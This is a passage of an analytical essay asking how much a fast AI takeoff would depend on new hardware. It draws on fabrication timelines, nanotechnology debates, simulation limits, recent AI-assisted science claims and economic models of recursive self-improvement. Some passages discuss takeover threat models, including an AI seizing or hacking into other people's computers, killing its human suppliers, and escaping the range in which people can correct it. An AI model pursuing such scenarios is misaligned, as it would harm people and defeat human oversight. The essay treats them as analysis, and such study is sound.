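All four technologies eventually succeeded, so this list leaves out devices such as the tunnelling transistor, which has still not reached mass production after decades of research. But human organisations with limited budgets did all of this work, and a superintelligence might have avoided many of their dead ends.

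Even copying a proven manufacturing process to a new factory takes years. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. Its first factory in Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took from April 2022 to December 2024. The supply of tools is also a bottleneck. ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, ships a few dozen a year.

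An AI could avoid most of this delay by designing chips for existing factories. A leading factory takes about three months to process a wafer, longer than the several weeks Jones cited in 1999, because modern chips have more layers. If the first version had a fault, the corrected version would take another three months, and the first large batch three more. Nine months to a year would therefore be fast for a new in-memory or reversible chip, even if the design took no time. The new chips would also displace other products until somebody built more factories.

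### What faster thinking leaves behind

Suppose a programme takes T years at human speed, and a share w of that time goes to waiting for physical steps. If thinking becomes s times faster, the programme takes

T × ((1 − w)/s + w)

Suppose a ten-year programme spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting. Thinking 100 times faster would cut the five years of thought to 18 days, but the five years of waiting would remain. The table shows the results for the same programme with different shares of waiting time.

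| Share spent waiting | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 5% | 7 months | 6 months |
| 1% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

Beyond a certain point, faster thinking makes almost no difference. An AI could finish the programme within a month only if the physical steps took less than 0.8% of the original ten years, however fast it thought.

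The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but a superintelligence could shorten it. Better judgement could make many experiments unnecessary. If the AI needed only one experiment in ten, the five years of waiting would shrink to six months. It could also find quicker ways to do an experiment.

Running experiments in parallel helps too, though only where one experiment does not depend on the result of another. If a share p of the physical work can be split among m sets of equipment, the waiting time is multiplied by

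1 − p + p/m

If 80% of a five-year wait could be divided among parallel sets of equipment, ten sets would cut the wait to 1.4 years. A hundred sets would cut it to just over one year, and no amount of equipment could bring it below one year. If only 50% could be divided, ten sets would leave a wait of 2.75 years. The AI would also have to get the equipment first, and producing a hundred low-temperature microscopes would itself be a manufacturing project.

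An AI could compare 1,000 recipes for a material at the same time, but it would have to run experiments one after another when each result determines the next. If a five-year wait consists of 20 three-month rounds, the AI has to reduce the number of rounds to finish sooner, for instance by trying many possible corrections at once instead of only the most likely one.

### Machines that copy themselves

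Molecular manufacturing is supposed to avoid slow factory construction because its machines would build more machines. Growing from a mass m to a mass M takes log₂(M/m) doublings. Going from 1e-15 kilograms, roughly the mass of a bacterium, to 1,000 kilograms is a factor of 1e18, or about 60 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time for 60 doublings |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| 1 hour | 2.5 days |
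| 1 day | 2 months |
| 1 week | 1 year and 2 months |
| 1 month | 5 years |

Faulty copies would not slow this growth much. If only half the copies worked, the working population would grow by 50% each cycle instead of 100%, and the same growth would take 102 cycles.

A useful amount of computing hardware might also weigh much less than a tonne. The supply of electricity would limit an AI using such hardware long before the copying did. On Drexler's figures, 1,000 kilograms of rod-logic processors would draw 600 gigawatts, so a 100-megawatt site could power only about 170 grams of them, which would take 47 doublings to make. Muireall's correction for thermal noise would reduce the mass that the site could power to between 1 and 8 grams.

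The growth depends on the machines making all of their own parts. If they needed a component from outside factories, they could multiply only as fast as those factories delivered it.

Most of the delay would come before the first replicator was built, and a fast doubling time is little evidence of how soon that would happen. If development took ten years and each doubling took a day, copying would add only two months. Halving the doubling time would save one month, while shortening development by a tenth would save a year.

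### The case for speed

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the boldest argument that a superintelligence could shorten development. It is set on an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and after about a month and a half people have 4.2 million bits, which form a picture. Another picture arrives ten years later. By studying each one for a decade, people work out much of the physics of the universe shown in the pictures. The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens, and humanity seems to be living in a simulation on a computer in their universe.

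Once the humans have learned to communicate, they talk their way onto the aliens' internet and read a few physics papers. They solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding in about a century and do their engineering in simulation. Then they order proteins by mail and get an unsuspecting alien to mix the vials, which produces their nanomachines. All this takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens.

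Yudkowsky argued that people learn only a tiny part of what they could from their observations. An extra bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Picking one design out of a million could therefore take as few as 20 bits, if they were exactly the right ones, and a single microscope image contains millions of bits. He claimed that an ideal superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

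In the story, the AI saves time in three ways. It needs few experiments because it learns a great deal from each one and from old papers. It does most of its testing in simulation. And it uses existing biological machinery and mail-order laboratories instead of building its first tools from scratch.

The story fits half a billion years of thinking into three days, a speed-up of 60 billion times. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is 60,000 times slower than that, but both versions assume that the laboratory steps fit into a few days.

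Yudkowsky accepts that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In three frames of ordinary video, an apple falls about 2 centimetres, and the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by roughly a billionth of that, less than the width of an atom. An AI could think of both theories, but it could not tell from the video which was right. This limit matters more in engineering, where the engineer has to know which of several possibilities is true of a particular material. Physicists already know the general laws that govern molecular machines. The missing facts concern particular surfaces, impurities and bonds, and the existing literature may not contain them.

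### What simulation leaves open

In principle, quantum mechanics predicts how any group of atoms will behave. But solving its equations exactly is impractical for more than a few atoms, because the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, most commonly density functional theory (DFT), which works with the density of the electrons instead of tracking each electron.

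The standard form of DFT needs about eight times as much computation when the number of atoms doubles. If a calculation for 200 atoms takes an hour, one for the 120,695 atoms in the molecular lock of Merkle and colleagues would take about 25,000 years on the same computer. Chemists have faster methods for large systems, including neural networks trained on DFT results. These networks reproduce the errors of DFT and can fail on arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data.

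Small errors in calculated energies matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 0.06 electronvolts in an energy barrier changes the predicted rate tenfold, and DFT is often off by more than that. An error of about that size could explain why the calculated bond strengths in CBN's experiments pointed to the wrong bond.

Simulations of diamond have been no more decisive. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, whose author writes as titotal, describes one of the Nanofactory Collaboration's studies of a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The germanium version failed in four out of five simulated attempts because the carbon tended to come away with the tool. In a later paper's more advanced simulation, the same version worked every time. Nobody has settled the matter by experiment.

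Moriarty's attempt to work on diamond ran into a problem that neither simulation addressed. When a microscope's tip loses its atomic shape on silicon, the operator can usually restore it with a voltage pulse or by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this. Moriarty told titotal that his group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back, which was often frustratingly slow. With more intelligence, the group might have chosen silicon sooner, but predicting the difficulty would have required thinking about how to repair the tip as well as about the reaction.

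A superintelligence could probably invent better approximations, but it would still have to run them on existing chips, which it would also need for its own thinking. Denser and more efficient computers could relieve this shortage, but the superintelligence would still be trying to build them.

### How much would AI speed up the work?

The Nanofactory Collaboration expected to solve its first three problems by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030. In 2023, titotal guessed that such factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. He then asked what machine learning could change over the next decade, assuming no intelligence explosion.

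He expected modern software to have brought modest gains in the theoretical work. The collaboration could have run somewhat more accurate calculations on more materials and written a few more papers. It might also have used the time to study silicon, which would have been more useful to the experimenters. For the laboratory work, he cited Moriarty's suggestions that machine learning could classify images, prepare microscope tips and position atoms. People would still have to prepare samples and find out why experiments had failed.

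CBN's results on silicon suggest that his 60-year estimate is somewhat pessimistic for the early stages. The later stages remain undemonstrated, as they were in 2023.

titotal argued that a superintelligence relying on human laboratory staff would have to work at their pace. To replace them, it would first have to build an automated laboratory, which would require human help and probably take more than a few years. High-quality chemical simulations can also take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

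The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the relevant question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He expected them to be limited by experimental data or computing power, not by a shortage of ideas. He argued that people carrying out an AI's instructions could work faster than the usual human pace because the AI would do the thinking. He thought the AIs might build an automated laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most, if a whole country cooperated.

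Kokotajlo put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50% and the chance that it would consist of diamondoid at 5%. He and titotal disagreed most about whether diamondoid factories are physically possible. Kokotajlo thought this was about 80% likely, while titotal put it at 0 to 10%. Both said their numbers were guesses.

Kokotajlo's argument about staff is convincing, since much of the time in a research project goes to deciding what to do next. But deciding faster wouldn't shorten the physical steps. Even his optimistic scenario lasts a year or more and starts with a million superintelligences, so it describes what might follow a takeoff better than what might cause one.

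### Results in chip design and materials

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows AI speeding up the early stages, though outsiders have confirmed few of the claims. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and automatic tests select the best, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google said its engineers had checked the change and included it in an upcoming AI chip. The change improved one small part of an already optimised design, and no outside laboratory has measured its effect.

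Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, proposes crystals with properties the user requests. Chemists in Shenzhen made one of its suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals, fairly close to the requested 200. An outside chemist later argued that the material had been known since 1972, so the case for a new discovery is weak, though the prediction was useful either way.

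A similar dispute arose over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded in 2024 that it had made no new materials, partly because its software had misidentified disordered versions of known compounds as new ones. The robots had worked quickly, but the results had been misinterpreted, an error of a kind that a superintelligence could plausibly correct.

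### The disputed enzyme discovery

The best-known recent claim is from biology. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its Claude model had found a previously unknown molecular system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search through 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search and narrowed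 about 3,500 enzymes to 20. Anthropic said this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said he had already found the same system. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which summarises a New York Times report, says he first identified the enzymes in 2022. He had uploaded drafts of his unpublished work to Claude and worried that Anthropic had used them for training. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication about the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not access those conversations.

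Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

If Mestre is right, his work is evidence that the pattern is real, but also that Claude was not the first to find it. By early October, no peer-reviewed paper had confirmed the result, and nobody knew what the system does. The agents had cut the search to less than a day, but finding the system's function would require slower laboratory experiments.

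### A project with laboratory work

Anthropic's next project covered more of the steps between an idea and a physical object. Vaults are hollow protein shells that biologists had found in animals and other complex organisms. In *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*, Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues searched about 15 billion proteins for relatives of the vault protein in bacteria, other simple microbes called archaea, and viruses. They then made some of the relatives they found in bacteria and examined the particles under an electron microscope.

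Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин* gives the results and the time savings:

- Of 44 candidate proteins, the team could produce 15, and 7 of these assembled into vault-like particles. Microscopy confirmed the shape of four.
- Purifying the particles took about 90 minutes instead of three days.
- The first complete structural model took 34 hours instead of several weeks.
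- One of Claude's suggestions, an additive that interfered with getting DNA into the cells, delayed the work by two weeks.

The purification result shows that thought can directly shorten a physical step. 凤凰网's *Anthropic公布Claude生物学研究成果* (2026) reports that Claude suggested loading the contents of broken cells straight into the column that separates particles by size. The 48-fold gain applied only to that step. The final structural maps took about another week, and the whole project lasted just under four months. Only 7 of the 44 candidates worked, and the researchers still had to make the proteins to find out which.

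Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that independent experts had not yet reviewed the results. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's resources. The bioinformatician Yuzhen Ye thought the work had relied on conventional experiments at least as much as on AI. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Mestre has questioned the independence of this project as well, and that Anthropic again denies using his work.

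The project lends some support to the biological part of Yudkowsky's argument. Within months, a team with AI help went from a database to self-assembling particles about 50 nanometres long, and made a larger version by adding repeated segments to the protein. The particles are soft, hollow shells produced by existing cells, so the project does not show how to get from proteins to stiff machinery.

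More laboratory work may be automated. Anthropic is investing in hardware that would let AI agents operate physical devices safely. But Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots would need to handle the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and that from the robotics he had seen, "we aren't really close".

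## How much takeoff arguments depend on a hardware leap

If new hardware takes months or years to arrive, a takeoff that lasts days or weeks has to happen on existing chips. The simplest way to test how much a takeoff argument depends on a hardware leap is to remove the leap and see how much of the argument still holds.

### Three routes to a sudden rise

Cannell argued that an AI could become vastly more capable within days in only three ways:

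- software that gets far more out of present chips;
- far better chips, or far more of them, from present factories;
- a wholly new manufacturing technology, such as nanotechnology.

He thought a fast takeoff possible but unlikely, and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives his reasons for doubting each route.

Cannell argued that software many orders of magnitude better would be very hard to find, because evolution had tested a vast range of circuits for intelligence and repeatedly converged on similar ones, which researchers then rediscovered as neural networks. He compared the search to video game development, where programmers soon reached the limits of each new generation of hardware. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replied that AlphaZero had trained on 5,000 specialised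 chips and played far more games than any person could, so it had not learned more efficiently than people do.

Cannell also expected each redesigned AI to need a new training run. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP and that each further level takes ten times more. All the world's high-end GPUs, fewer than a million at the time, could perform about 1e26 FLOP a day. If the higher figure is right, an AI that controlled all of them would fall just short of reaching one level above human in a week. If the lower figure is right, Cannell thought it might gain three levels in that time, though by his numbers the third alone would take ten days.

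Ordinary progress has already loosened this limit. About seven 100-megawatt sites of Rubin chips could perform 1e26 FLOP a day at 16-bit precision and peak speed. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*), although nobody knows how far this can go.

Cannell noted that new GPUs from present factories take months or years to arrive and that CMOS is approaching its limits. Renting or hacking into other people's computers would not add many orders of magnitude of computing power either, because the AI would probably have started on one of the largest computers in the world. He estimated that even the largest supercomputers were just under four orders of magnitude more powerful than his home GPUs.

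He called nanotechnology "probably mostly a pipe dream". In his view, living cells are already about as good as practical molecular machines can be, so a workable nanotechnology would produce something like a million brains in vats, which would need years or decades to learn. CBN's experiments on silicon have weakened this argument by demonstrating a kind of construction that no cell performs, but they are still far from building a computer.

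### One route is enough

Cannell's critics replied that these routes are alternatives, so a takeoff needs only one of them. They suggested making more GPUs, working on reversible computing or optical links, and growing brain tissue for computation. Cannell answered that such projects take time and that the gains from the examples he had heard would not multiply together.

The critics are right that the chance of at least one route working cannot be lower than the chance for the most promising one. Smaller gains can also combine, since software that is ten times more efficient, running on a hundred times as many chips, does a thousand times as much useful work. But the routes that involve manufacturing share many of the same delays, so adding more of them does little to raise the chance of a takeoff within weeks.

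This reply also makes the hardware leap less important, because better software might be enough on its own.

### Removing the leap from the totals

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each kind of progress could go before reaching physical limits. They measure this progress in effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

- Better software could add about 13 OOM.
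- Better chips could add about 2 OOM within the present paradigm, or 6 in total if they approached the Landauer limit.
- Making more chips could add about 5 OOM with energy captured on Earth. AI chips might use 100 times their present share of electricity, and solar power could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Collecting all the sun's energy in space could add another 9.

The table removes the hardware leap by reducing the gain from chip technology from 6 OOM to 2. The last two columns repeat the test with only 3 OOM from software, a low figure chosen arbitrarily.

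| Sources of progress | Total with the leap | Without it | With the leap, software at 3 | Without it, software at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Software and chip technology | 19 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Software, chip technology and production on Earth | 24 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| The same with solar power from space | 33 | 29 | 23 | 19 |

Without the hardware leap, the full total on Earth falls from 24 orders of magnitude to 20, while a rise driven by software alone is unaffected. The lost factor of 10,000 is about the difference between the 1e25 FLOP that Cannell gives for training GPT-4 and the 1e29 FLOP that Davidson and colleagues assumed for GPT-6. A takeoff without the leap could therefore still be very large, but it would end with much less computation.

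These totals are upper limits. Covering much of the Earth with solar panels or replacing the world's chips would take far longer than a hard takeoff. In the first few weeks, nearly all the gain would have to come from software and from existing computers that the AI could rent or seize.

### If software has less room

The software estimate is the largest number in the calculation and the least certain. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that a person's brain performs about 1e24 FLOP while learning over a lifetime. If training GPT-6 took 1e29 FLOP and each operation were as useful as one of the brain's, AI training would be 5 OOM less efficient than human learning. They then add 4 to 12 OOM because people spend little of their lives in focused study, could learn from much better material, and have brains shaped by biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 OOM, with a midpoint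 of 13.

The first part depends on a guess that a future model would take 1e29 FLOP to train. A 100-megawatt Rubin site running at its peak 8-bit rate would need about four and a half years to perform that many, so the guess was high for a training run on one such site. If a model of the same ability needed only 1e27 FLOP, the gap to the brain would be 3 OOM and the total about 11 OOM. The second part, which accounts for most of the range, came from an analysis that Davidson had not yet published.

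Cannell thought the brain's algorithms were already reasonably efficient and expected only limited gains from better ones, which implies a much lower figure. If software supplied 3 OOM, a software-driven takeoff would stop after a thousandfold gain, and the leap would supply 4 of the 9 OOM available from software and chip technology together. If software gains are small, the argument for takeoff therefore depends heavily on new hardware.

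However, even a thousandfold gain might be enough for a dangerous AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands those companies now employ. This estimate is for present chips, so it would not change even if Davidson's 13 orders of magnitude were much too high.

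### Can AI research sustain itself on present chips?

A takeoff without new hardware needs a feedback loop in which better AI produces better software, which produces better AI. The loop has to overcome diminishing returns, because researchers find the easier improvements first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) models this loop. Its main calculation holds the supply of computation fixed and measures an AI's ability by its score on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

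1. Suppose software makes training 2.7 times more efficient. This raises the score by about 6.5 points, if better software helps as much as more computation does.
2. Each point makes research more productive by some fraction g. The total gain in research effort is 6.5g on a logarithmic scale.
3. More research effort improves the software further. Software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so a given proportional rise in effort should eventually produce an equal rise in efficiency.
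4. The loop sustains itself if one trip around it returns more than went in. That requires 6.5 × g > 1, or g above about 15%.

To estimate g, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts g at about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

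Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They also expect each point is now worth more than it was in 2025, so an average over the whole period may understate the current value. The threshold is also uncertain. They list several estimates of how fast software efficiency improves, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort still grew threefold a year.

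| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the threshold falls below 9%, and the loop would already sustain itself. The conclusion that it does not therefore depends on the threefold estimate being right. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in a note on the same work that its researchers cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

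Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found the same uncertainty with a different model. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does with a given amount of computation. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck because they still have to do the tasks that AI cannot. A fixed stock of chips has to cover more work if AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient.

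Tadepalli calculated how many times capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. A result above 1 means that progress can accelerate. He obtained 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, the latter with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew random values from the ranges for all his inputs, a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware occurred in 49% of cases. That share was zero in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out possible shortages of computation for training and experiments, so the true chance could well be lower.

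Both models are about whether progress would accelerate, not whether takeoff would take days. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from three areas of AI research that imply progress would accelerate once AI had taken over all the research. If nothing else slowed it, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. That is much slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff. A hardware leap could shorten this timeline only if it arrived early, and even a new chip made in existing factories would probably take nine months or more.

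### What the laboratories have measured

AI companies report that AI does a rapidly growing share of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its staff moving from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August.

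Willison (2026) describes a chart published by OpenAI in which its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure their research output. Even if AI writes most of a company's code, people may still decide which experiments to run.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a measurement closer to that kind of judgement. Anthropic compared how well its models and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

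Results are less impressive when AI is tested on complete improvements to AI training. METR examined a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. It estimated that each 1% gain had taken people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at an assumed wage. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 of computation. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

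Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples within its reach and leaves the higher ones for people. The robot can clear the lower branches very quickly and then add almost nothing until somebody builds a taller robot. In this model, rapid early gains from AI research would be weak evidence that the gains will continue.

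### When the leap matters more

A takeoff would depend more on hardware if software research needed ever more computation. Researchers have to test their ideas, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra thought can replace experiments. They looked at how four AI companies balanced staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as the prices of both changed.

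Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they counted computation. When they counted the total available for research, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation was 2.58 (anything above 1 means companies can readily replace one with the other). When they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, adding researchers without running more large experiments would achieve almost nothing, and an explosion driven by software alone would be implausible. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company used a third as much computation for research as for training, so we can't tell from their data which version is right.

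New hardware would not by itself solve this problem. With 10,000 times more computation, a company could run 10,000 times as many experiments at the present size. But if it also made its largest model 10,000 times bigger, it could run no more experiments at the new size than it could at the old one. To run more, the AI would have to use much of the extra computation for research instead of for a larger successor.

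Extra computation also has little value while AI cannot do some of the research. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited computation raises research output to at most (1 − α)^(−2.56) times what the human researchers produce alone. When AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about sixfold, so most of a 10,000-fold leap would be wasted. When it can do 90%, the limit is about 360-fold. A superintelligence that could do nearly all the tasks would benefit much more.

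Even then, a single leap would not change whether the loop sustains itself, because Tadepalli's condition depends on how strongly research improves efficiency and capability, not on the size of the computer. A leap would speed up the research at once, but the extra speed would fade if each round of progress brought smaller gains than the last. To maintain that speed, the AI would need a series of hardware improvements and would have to wait for each one to be manufactured.

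A shortage of power would make efficient chips more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. If such limits held AI's energy supply to ten times the present level, and software could add only 3 OOM, the total gain would be 10 OOM with the hardware leap and 6 without it. The leap would then account for 40% of the available orders of magnitude.

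Reversible chips would worsen a shortage of chip factories, because they run more slowly and the same work would take more of them. In-memory chips need no new kind of factory, but they would improve efficiency at most about tenfold. Only a substrate with its own fast manufacturing method, as molecular machinery is supposed to have, would remove the need for more chip factories.

Some arguments also need an AI that can survive without people. Cannell notes that GPUs lose their value within a few years, and an AI that had killed its suppliers would eventually need new ones. Molecular manufacturing would provide these GPUs, but so would robots that could run the existing supply chain. Such an argument requires the AI to make chips without people, but the chips could be no more efficient than today's. One of Cannell's critics understood Yudkowsky to expect the hard takeoff mostly after the AI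 had killed nearly everyone. In that version, the danger to people doesn't depend on the hardware leap, because the AI wins before it happens.

### Can anyone test these arguments?

Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory untestable. They think a theory about future systems should also predict something about earlier ones, and that Yudkowsky and Soares fit each new observation to their theory afterwards. They accept that demanding an example of an unfriendly superintelligence would be unreasonable.

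They also reject the idea of a sharp line between an AI that is too weak to resist control and one that could kill everyone. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. A sudden leap in either hardware or software could take an AI through that range too quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slow progress would not help much. They compare AIs to captive dragons that will turn on their owners once fully grown, however long that takes.

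Readers of the essay defended arguments from logic. One wrote that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so waiting to observe it would be a mistake. Another objected to accepting only empirical evidence. These are reasonable answers to a demand for direct proof, but an argument from logic still needs true premises, and people can check many of the premises about takeoff now.

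Cannell wanted a detailed technical proposal whose risks engineers could assess, but he acknowledged that publishing a correct one might show somebody how to build the dangerous AI. He withheld some of his own evidence against a fast takeoff for much the same reason, so readers cannot fully check either side.

The recent economic models are easier to test. Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold would be wrong if AI progress sustained an acceleration on fixed hardware while the gain per point stayed well below 15%. Testing this requires data on how fast software efficiency improves inside AI companies, how they divide their spending, and how much AI contributes to research. The companies could measure all of this but have published only some of it.

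Each year without a takeoff adds less evidence against one than Cannell suggests, unless someone has also measured the feedback in AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that research could become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be fast for other reasons.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped nearly as much as doubling both, a takeoff would depend little on better chips, but if it hardly helped, hardware would soon limit software progress.
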